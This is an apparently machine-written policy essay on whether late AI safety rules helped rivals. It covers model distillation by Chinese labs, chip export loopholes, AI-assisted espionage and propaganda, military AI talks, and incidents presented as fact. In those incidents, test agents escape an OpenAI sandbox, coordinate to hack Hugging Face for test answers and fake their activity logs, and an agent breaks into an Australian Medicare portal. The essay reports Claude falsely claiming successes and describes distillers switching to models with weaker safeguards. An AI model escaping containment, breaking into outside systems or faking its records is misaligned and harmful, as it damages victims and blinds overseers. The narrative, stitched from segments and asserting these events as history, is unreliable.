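Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure this. Anthropic's figures count requests rather than improvements in the models.

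Anthropic says that in its own experiments, distillation brought significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds the benefits very uneven. Copying can greatly improve a skill that a laboratory has no good way to train by itself, but most distillation consists of using a strong model to clean up existing data. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as detection improves, according to Axios.

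The Chinese company ByteDance apparently thought copying was valuable but gave it up anyway. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned it from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*).

Distillation can help a developer narrow a competitor's lead, but it is a poor way to overtake, because the developer can't copy a model until the competitor releases it. Copying can begin soon after that. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

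Copying may do more harm to security than to competition. The measures that stop Claude from helping with weapons or hacking do not carry over to a model distilled from it. Anthropic has found that a model distilled from a frontier model can help people reach dangerous capabilities even when the copied answers say little about biology or hacking. According to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, Anthropic warned in September that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivaled Claude Mythos at hacking. Anthropic had caught Z.ai targeting the hacking skills of American models shortly before GLM-5.3's release, but this does not show how much of the model's ability came from copying.

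### Whether a safety rule would have stopped it

Most AI safety rules would not have stopped this copying. California's duty applies to model weights, which distillers never access. Anthropic's terms already forbade distillation, and using stolen credit cards was already a crime. The accused companies are in China, where American prosecutors can't easily reach them.

Companies' own measures seem to matter more. Anthropic now summarises Claude's reasoning, blocks requests that look like extraction and makes suspicious customers prove who they are. In October it said early results showed distillers were getting 90 to 99 percent less data, according to EconoTimes. A cut of that size would have reduced Alibaba's 151 million exchanges to between 1.5 and 15 million. Even a 90 percent cut leaves a serious problem, because 15 million is almost as many exchanges as all three companies in the February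 disclosure made together.

The best argument for a rule is that Z.ai moved to easier targets when it met resistance. Its researchers first tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable but gave up because of the model's safeguards. They switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, expressly because they judged the protections there to be weaker. A law requiring every frontier developer to verify customers and detect extraction could have closed off these easier targets, so its absence probably did help a rival. But few people who warn about late AI safety rules have in mind a rule about customers' identity.

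Export law is the other option. The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that the Commerce Department can restrict access to a model as well as sales of chips. The US government also threatened sanctions over Kimi K3 in July. According to Lawfare, the White House's plans are unlikely to frighten Chinese laboratories. ByteDance's ban came years before the threats, so it is not evidence that the threats work.

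### The chips Nvidia made for China

Chip export controls are the closest thing to a natural experiment on late rules. The United States set a limit in October 2022, companies found a way to stay under it, and the government took a year to respond.

The rule of 7 October 2022 required a license to sell China a chip that met two thresholds. The first was a computing score of at least 4,800, found by multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The second was the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The rule covered Nvidia's A100, which performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992 (312 × 16), and exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

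The controls applied only to chips that exceeded both thresholds, so Nvidia only needed to get below one. It slowed the connection and left the computing speed unchanged.

| Chip | Computing score | Connection, gigabytes per second | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800, for China | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |
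| H800, for China | About 15,800 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H20, for China | 2,368 | 900 | Allowed | Allowed |

On 17 October 2023, a year and ten days after the first rule, the Commerce Department dropped the connection threshold, so the A800 and H800 now needed licenses. Nvidia then designed the H20, which computes much more slowly but is good at running trained models. The government did not restrict it until April 2025.

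Chinese companies used the delay to buy chips. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year, for $1 billion, and another $4 billion of chips for 2024. The new rule came before most of the second order could be delivered, so only the chips Nvidia had already delivered should be attributed to the delay.

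DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s for 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days, according to its December 2024 technical report. At $2 per chip-hour, the training cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. To cope with the slower connections, DeepSeek devoted 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to communication. The limit Washington had chosen was therefore a nuisance that a good engineering team could work around. The 100,000 A800s could have supplied about 15 clusters with the same computing speed as DeepSeek's.

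It is harder to say what would have happened if the first rule had covered the H800. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had reportedly bought about 10,000 A100s before any rule existed. By rated speed, matching 2,048 H800s takes about 6,500 A100s for 16-bit arithmetic, or 13,000 for the faster 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used for much of the work. Even by the 8-bit figure, training on 10,000 A100s would have taken about 74 days instead of 57. In practice the older chips would have done worse, and High-Flyer may have needed them for other work. Still, the delay in the rule may have saved DeepSeek some weeks and a good deal of trouble rather than made V3 possible.

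### What chip controls can tell us about safety rules

This is good evidence that delay in trade controls helps a rival. The rule had a specific flaw, the dates are known, and Chinese companies obtained chips that the corrected rule would have denied them. Those chips work for years, so the companies could keep using them after the rule was corrected. It is uncertain how much difference the chips made.

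A late safety rule usually leaves a weakness at home that an adversary still has to find and exploit, whereas a late chip control lets a rival buy something useful. Chip controls slow the rival and lose American companies some sales, while safety rules may slow the country's own developers. Officials can read a chip's speed off its data sheet, but there is no comparable measure yet of a model's safety.

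Companies can respond to AI safety rules in the same ways they responded to chip controls. Nvidia designed its products to fall just under a threshold, and AI developers could build models just under the size at which a safety law applies. Chinese buyers placed large orders while they still could, and the EU's exemption for high-risk systems already on the market gives suppliers a similar reason to sell early.

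Chip controls can also fail even when they are in place on time. Three people told The Information that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell chips, which US rules already barred Chinese companies from buying. If so, the problem was enforcement. The White House has accused Moonshot of obtaining banned chips, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

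### New controls in the defence bill

The Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again in November 2026 with a rule that restricts sales to third-party data centers in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licenses for five more countries, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal over Nvidia's chip sales. US prosecutors are looking into whether Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer based in Singapore, helped smuggle Nvidia products to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit."

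Congress is close to passing further export controls. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that lawmakers moved in July to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. On 9 December, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that all three were in the House's final version and that Congress was on track to pass them within days. A similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, had dropped out of the previous year's bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

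The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Since US rules already bar those sales, the act would mainly stop a president from allowing them. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the H200, which Washington permits case by case, is a generation behind Blackwell. The Match Act concerns chipmaking equipment.

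The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling, which is closer to what allegedly happened with Kimi K3. It would require exporters to have a way to verify that chips have not been diverted, such as location checks or audits. The version a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose this requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the original bill of May 2025 had shorter deadlines, and that audits do little if smugglers know when inspectors are coming.

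## Attacks and accidents involving AI systems

Copied models and banned chips mainly help a rival catch up, while a security gap does harm when somebody uses an AI system to attack a target. By December 2026, enough attacks and accidents had become public to examine whether each would have turned out differently if a rule had been in force on time.

### Espionage with a commercial model

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an early case in which hackers used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, to break into other organizations' computers. The hackers targeted about 30 organizations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic: China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Automate Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). Anthropic attributed the campaign "with high confidence" to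 a group backed by the Chinese state.

Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. If staff time limits how many operations a hacking group can run, that much automation lets the same people run five to ten times as many. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude sometimes reported false successes and the hackers had to check its results. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

The campaign took place in September 2025, before California's SB 53 was in force and before the European Commission could enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Earlier enforcement of either would have changed little, because Anthropic had already published the kind of safety plan that SB 53 requires. It also watched for misuse, closed the hackers' accounts and warned the victims. The hackers were already breaking the law, apparently from a country where American prosecutors cannot reach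 them.

A duty to verify customers' identities might have done more, since Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. But a state agency can probably set up a convincing front company. The case for a rule is stronger for other developers. Anthropic found this campaign because it was monitoring its customers, and a company that doesn't do so would not have found or disclosed it.

Newer figures are hard to interpret. Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software, lists one hacking group for the November 2025 report and 37 group labels for the misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026. The later report also covers the copying of models, so not every label represents a cyberattack, and Anthropic may have become better at detecting misuse. The rise does show that the 2025 campaign was not an isolated case.

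### Propaganda from Russia and Iran

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to create fake documents that were presented as leaks, and ran a fake research center in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know who they were working for. Some of the claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them.

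The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under those journalists' names in about a dozen outlets. That is about 14 articles per journalist, which a small team of writers could manage without AI. The social media comments they wrote with AI appear to have drawn little attention.

It is hard to think of an AI safety rule that would have stopped either campaign. OpenAI was already looking for such accounts and closing them. A law requiring labels on AI-written text would rely on the operators to apply them, and people who invent journalists are unlikely to comply. The operators could also switch to an open-weight model, which they could run without an account that its developer could close. Checks by editors that their contributors were real people would probably have done more than such a rule to stop the Iranian articles.

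### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Many proposed AI safety rules aim to stop models from helping people make biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on whether models give beginners useful help in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use leading AI models from mid-2025 or a group that had only the internet, and both groups attempted the same laboratory tasks. The researchers registered their analysis in advance and used independent judges, which makes it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards.

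The AI group did no better on the main measure, which was finishing the core tasks. About 5.2 percent of the AI group (roughly four of 77 people) finished them, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group (roughly five of 76).

With so few successes, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The AI group would have needed 13 or 14 successes, almost three times as many as the internet group, for a statistically significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

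A rule requiring companies to block this kind of help in mid-2025 would therefore probably have prevented little harm by amateurs. The result is less useful for deciding whether to wait any longer, because the models in the trial were well over a year old by December 2026 and the trial included no one with scientific training, who may be better at using a model's advice.

### Restricted release and the time it buys

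In a restricted release, a developer gives a dangerous model to defenders before anyone else. The main example is Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Organizations that run or maintain important software use the model to find and fix flaws in that software, then send the fixes to their users. The developer can release the model more widely once the worst flaws are fixed or once safeguards stop customers from using the model to attack.

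Defenders lose their head start once attackers can get an equally good model without safeguards. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability. That is about twice the 93-day lag that Raschka measured for overall ability in December, so restrictions on closed models give defenders more time against hacking than the overall lag would imply.

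At that lag, an open-weight model equal to Mythos Preview would have been expected in October or November 2026. In September, Anthropic warned that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivaled Mythos at hacking. If the warning was right, defenders had about five months before a Chinese company had a comparable model. They could have less time if someone stole the model or gained unauthorized access, as reportedly happened with Mythos.

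Whether five or six months is enough depends on how quickly people install repairs. The table is based on the assumptions that a repair is ready on the first day and that the share of systems without it keeps halving at a steady rate over 6.5 months.

| Time for half of the exposed systems to install the repair | Still exposed after 6.5 months |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1% |
| 3 months | 22% |
| 6 months | 47% |
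| 12 months | 69% |

Web browsers that update themselves belong near the top of the table, while hospital equipment and factory controls, which their owners may update once a year or less, belong near the bottom. If finding a flaw and writing the repair takes two months, the share still exposed in the three-month row rises from 22 to 35 percent. A government that wants more benefit from restricted release could therefore require operators of critical infrastructure to install repairs faster, without a new rule for AI developers.

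Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos voluntarily, so a law requiring such restrictions would matter mainly for developers that preferred to sell a similar model immediately.

Restriction also hinders defenders outside the program. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that when an American model hacked Hugging Face, an American company, in July, a Chinese open-weight model helped with the defense. A rule that kept capable open-weight models from attackers would also have kept them from Hugging Face.

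### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model could hack. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that researchers had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. They relied instead on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access. AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) got out of the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to the test.

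The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where they could communicate, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. The company detected and stopped the intrusion without help, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test, KQED reported.

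Other developers then checked their own records. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three, or about one in 47,000, in which its models had hacked into outside organizations, according to *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026). At that rate, a million such tests would produce about 21 break-ins. Meta disclosed a similar case in August, and Google disclosed three in September.

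No rival state or criminal is known to have sent the agents in these accidents, stolen data through them or followed them into the systems they entered. The accidents show that developers lacked binding duties to test dangerous models safely and to report what goes wrong. That is a serious failing, but it doesn't show that an enemy took advantage of the missing rules. The accidents do show that AI agents can break into real companies with no human directing them, which makes it more plausible that an enemy could use such agents soon.

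### Why California's law did not apply

SB 53 had been in force for six months when the agents broke into Hugging Face. The law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

The law lists four kinds of critical incident. Three of them require actual harm, such as an injury, and the break-in injured nobody. Arnold and Llerena explain that the fourth applies only if the model used deception to get around its developer's controls, the deception occurred outside a test designed to provoke it, and the incident demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

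In July, they thought the first two conditions were arguable and the third was the hardest to meet. The case for deception grew stronger in late August, when outside investigators found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The catastrophe condition is still open to dispute. Arnold and Llerena object that a government often needs a report to learn whether an incident shows a higher risk, so it makes little sense to require proof of that risk before anyone has to report.

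An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that legislators narrowed the bill before they passed it, so that some categories of incident count only if they cause harm. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words. If both laws had been in force in July, OpenAI could have made the same argument in all three states. Earlier effective dates would not have fixed this problem, because it comes from the laws' scope.

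The veto of California's SB 1047 is a more likely case of harmful delay. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that he believes it would have covered the break-in. A former OpenAI employee estimated that it would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Governor Newsom's office replied that he had signed SB 53, which is meant to be updated as threats change.

The bill's wording leaves it unclear whether Wiener is right about coverage. The bill would have required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and its definition of an incident included a model acting without a user's request. However, an incident counted only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a catastrophe, and SB 53 has a similar condition that OpenAI could dispute.

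SB 1047 would have been less likely to prevent the break-in. The bill's kill switch would have worked only if someone knew when to use it, and Hugging Face stopped the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The yearly outside audits that the bill would have required from January 2026 had a better chance, because an auditor might have noticed that the sandbox was weak or that OpenAI was not watching its tests closely enough.

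The strongest argument for the bill is that a duty to report earlier incidents would have given state officials several weeks to question OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May, and Reuters linked its agents to the hijacking of a German website that month. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the think tank Encode AI, says OpenAI seems to have "continued business as usual" despite the warning signs. A report would not have forced the company to stop, but a regulator's scrutiny would have made it harder to carry on.

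OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and now wants the law that replaced it to be tougher, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Two members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local that they have no regrets. Khanna thinks the federal government should regulate AI instead.

### The Medicare portal in Australia

Another OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website on 18 June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved both public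 and non-public data. The government said the agent had not accessed any personal information.

The breach happened on the morning of 19 June in Australia, when an AI agent used a hole in the website of the agency responsible for Medicare. OpenAI apparently did not notice the breach for up to 54 days. Its security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs, but OpenAI did not email the agency about the hole until 10 September, 29 days later and 83 days after the breach.

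If Australia had required companies to report such a breach within 15 days of discovering it, and if OpenAI discovered this one on 12 August, the email would have been due by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it came. A 72-hour deadline would have brought it forward by almost four weeks. Neither deadline would have shortened the first 54 days, because a company cannot report a breach before noticing it. Requiring companies to monitor agents while they run could have saved much more time than either deadline.

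The government was also slow. OpenAI emailed an address for tips from the public, and staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. A reporting law could have named an office to receive such messages and pass them on.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). OpenAI's delay created a weakness that an attacker could have used, since the hole was there for nearly three months without the agency's knowledge. The documents give no sign that anyone else found it. Albanese's government plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

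Several companies took months to disclose their accidents, and often somebody else revealed them first.

| Accident | When it happened | When it became public | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, German website | May | September | Reuters |
| Google's Gemini, three companies | May | 18 September | Google, after a newspaper asked |
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | 18 June | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
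| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | July | 16 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI on 21 July |

Google's case is the clearest argument for a reporting law. The company confirmed the three hacks only when The Wall Street Journal asked about them, about four months after they happened. If Google had been required to report them, the public would not have had to depend on a journalist's inquiry.

### OpenAI's pauses

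OpenAI paused or delayed work on its models several times after the break-in. In August it announced that its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical threshold, at which it might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks without human help. It paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls, according to Fortune (2026). On 26 September it paused the training of its most advanced models, a day after disclosing that its agents had used US government websites in unexpected ways. Two days later it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers raised safety concerns, as Ortutay reports.

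A strict law might have ordered similar steps. But OpenAI decided when each pause began and could decide when it ended, so the pauses were not credible safeguards in the sense used here. OpenAI did not pause after the warning signs in May, and the break-in followed. A rule requiring a halt after the first escape could have made a difference, provided someone recognized the escape.

The pauses also affect the competitive gap, because OpenAI lost time in August and September when it had to stop and repair its controls. A rule requiring secure test environments might have slowed OpenAI less than the accidents did, if it had prevented them. Confirming this would require knowing how long the training pause lasted and how much a better sandbox would have cost, but OpenAI has published neither.

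### The lawsuit in California

States did not need an AI law to act quickly against OpenAI after the break-in. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* reports that on 3 August, 15 state attorneys general told the company to keep its records of the incident, citing consumer-protection and privacy laws. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on 20 August, and California's did so on 30 September.

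On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and the doctrine of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards and deceived the public about its safety practices. In the complaint he calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during tests in more than 80 incidents, but had disclosed only 27 to the public.

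OpenAI says that Bonta has singled it out over a problem that every major AI company has found. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, says in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. But OpenAI confined the independent investigators to 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. An official investigator with legal powers would not have had to accept those terms.

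The penalties could be trivial or enormous for OpenAI, depending on how the court counts violations. The law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and the suit names two OpenAI entities. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each entity, the total would be $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted one violation for every customer a company deceived, and by that method a million deceived customers would bring the total to $5 billion. Bonta also wants the court to take away profits from the alleged violations and order the company to change its practices.

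If the plaintiff wins, general laws will have partly made up for a missing AI safety rule, which would weaken the claim that the delay left the public unprotected. But the suit came four months after the break-in, and a court may take years to decide it. The Unfair Competition Law also lacks instructions for building a secure test environment, which a specific rule could have given OpenAI before the test began.

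### What happened when states adopted breach laws at different times

None of these cases can show how much harm a late security rule causes on average. To measure that, researchers need to compare many places that adopted the same rule at different times. They can't do this with AI laws yet, but they can with data-breach laws, which US states adopted at different times. California was the first state to require companies to tell people when someone had stolen or exposed their personal data. Its law took effect in 2003, and most other states followed over the next few years.

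Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used this staggered adoption to estimate the laws' effect. They took reports of identity theft to the Federal Trade Commission, state by state, from 2002 to 2009. Comparing each state before and after its law would not have been enough, because identity theft was changing everywhere for other reasons. They therefore compared the change in states that adopted a law with the change over the same period in states that had not. In the simplest version,

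effect = (*A* after − *A* before) − (*B* after − *B* before),

where *A* is a state that adopts the law and *B* is one that does not. Suppose reports fall from 100 to 90 per 100,000 people in *A* and from 100 to 96 in *B*. The fall of 4 in *B* shows what would probably have happened in *A* anyway, so the law gets credit for the remaining 6.

One study found that data breach notification laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6 percent on average. This is the closest thing to a causal estimate of the harm from delaying a security rule, but it is not robust. An earlier version of the study, with data only to 2007, found a reduction of just 2 percent, according to Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* quotes that version's conclusion that there was "no statistically significant effect".

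The study may also understate the laws' effect, for two reasons. The Federal Trade Commission counts reports of identity theft, and a letter about a breach may prompt people to check their accounts and report thefts they would otherwise have missed. And a national company that improved its security because of California's law would have protected its customers in Texas too. On the other hand, states did not adopt the laws at random. If the states that acted early were also taking other steps against identity theft, the study could give the laws too much credit.

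Later researchers disagree about whether the laws made companies more secure. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023) finds "precisely estimated nulls" for the effect on the number of breaches, whatever the type of company, breach or law. It suggests that inconsistent standards and poor information for the public may explain the failure, and that a single federal law might do better. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* also uses the fact that states adopted the laws at different times, but finds significantly fewer breaches after the laws took effect. Breaches are hard to count because many become public only when a law forces companies to disclose them.

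*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the laws' effectiveness "far from settled" when introducing its own test of them. Kesari (2024) argues that the laws differ too much to treat as one. Some require companies to tell a regulator as well as their customers, some let victims sue, and they differ on how likely harm must be before a company has to tell anyone. An average over all of them could hide a few that work well. The same could easily be true of AI incident laws, given how much the wording of SB 53 mattered in July.

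If the 6 percent estimate is right, it can also be used to estimate roughly how much delay cost. Romanosky and colleagues put American losses from identity theft at $56 billion in 2005, with data breaches causing up to 35 percent of known cases. If those cases cost as much on average as the others, breaches accounted for up to $19.6 billion. Having the laws nationwide would have prevented 6 percent of that, so each year of delay would have cost up to about $1.2 billion. The figure falls to about $400 million with the earlier estimate of 2 percent, and to zero if the laws had no effect.

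## Military AI without agreed rules

Most civilian AI laws do not apply to armed forces, so the gap in defence comes mostly from the scope of the laws rather than from delays. For example, the EU's postponed duties will apply to software that ranks job applicants from December 2027, but even then they will not cover an army's targeting software.

### The military exemption

The AI Act excludes purely military and national security systems, whether an army or a private contractor runs them. Its preamble gives as reasons that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law is a better place for rules on the use of force. An excluded system has to comply with the Act once it is used for another purpose, for example if a police force borrows an army's image-recognition system to look for suspects.

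California's SB 53 has a narrower exemption. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so a developer doesn't have to plan for harm that the armed forces lawfully cause with its model.

Civilian rules can still affect armies indirectly, because armies buy many of their models from companies that also serve the public. If a law makes a company test its main model for dangerous behaviour, a military version built on that model may benefit from those tests. But the company may change the military version afterwards, and no civilian regulator will check the result.

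### What already binds armed forces

Armed forces must follow the law of armed conflict whatever technology they use. Commanders must distinguish military targets from civilians and do what is feasible to verify a target before attacking it. They must also call off an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. None of these duties specifies how accurate a targeting program has to be, how old its data may be or who must test it.

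Some governments have partly filled this gap with their own rules. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, permits autonomous weapons but requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and realistic tests against an opponent trying to defeat the system. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The Pentagon's leaders can also rewrite the directive without congressional approval.

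The directive covers weapons, so it mostly doesn't apply to software that only recommends targets to a person, who then orders a strike with an ordinary missile.

### The talks in Geneva and A Coruña

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. In 2023 they told a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement. By September 2026 more than 70 states were ready to negotiate from that draft, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that the group agreed on a text that month, though campaigners accused the United States and Russia of trying to weaken it.

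The member states met in November to decide what to do with the text. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. The meeting ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord, binding or not, by 2028. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to Newsday's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

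In this area of defence, governments have missed the 2026 deadline that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, set for starting negotiations on a treaty.

In the UN General Assembly, no country has a veto and the majorities are large, but the resolutions are not binding.

| Vote on autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
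| Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| Committee, 2026 | 163 | – | – |

The 2024 figures come from Human Rights Watch (2024), which lists Russia, Belarus and North Korea as the three opponents and China as abstaining. The later figures come from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) and two reports by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) and *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support has barely moved in two years, so another large majority probably won't persuade the few states that matter most.

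A separate United Nations resolution in 2025, on human control of AI in nuclear command, passed by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France were among those that voted against it. The American, British and French governments had said in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so at least these three may have objected more to the resolution than to the principle of human control.

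Support for voluntary principles has fallen. At the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, officials discussed a 20-point declaration. The declaration called for human oversight of AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and training, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026). Of the 85 countries present, only 35 signed at first. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Ukraine.

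More than 50 countries endorsed the first summit's document in 2023, and more than 60 endorsed the second's in 2024. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, notes that the 2026 document is the first that neither the United States nor China supported. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that some delegates blamed tensions between Washington and its European allies rather than the document's content.

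### Restraint and testing

Opponents of binding rules argue that countries that restrain their own military AI give an advantage to rivals that don't, a concern that also underlies the race models. This concern has a practical basis in war, since jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that can finish the attack by itself keeps working. A treaty would also be hard to verify, because a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical and differ only in their software.

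Supporters of rules reply that untested systems can kill civilians or friendly troops, and that an enemy can learn to deceive them. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries, which relied heavily on automation, shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three allied aircrew. AI could make such errors more uniform than those of soldiers, because a decoy that fools one copy of a program can fool every copy. If this argument is right, rules that require testing make an army stronger.

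An invented example shows when each side is right. An army flies 100 drone attacks a month, and jamming cuts the link in 60 of them. With remote control alone, only the other 40 succeed. Untested autonomous software hits the right target in 60 percent of the jammed attacks, which adds 36 successes a month. Six months of testing would raise that rate to 80 percent, for 48 added successes a month instead of 36.

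If the army fields the software immediately, it has 216 extra successes by the time the tested version is ready. The tested version then produces 12 more successes a month than the untested one, so it takes another 18 months to make up the difference, or two years from the start. An army fighting for survival might reasonably decide not to wait for testing.

The result changes if the enemy finds a way to fool the untested software after ten months. The untested version then stops at 360 extra successes, and the tested version passes it about three and a half months later if testing had found and fixed the same weakness. Counting dead civilians and friendly troops would strengthen the case for testing. But an army that fields software early can improve it with what it learns in combat.

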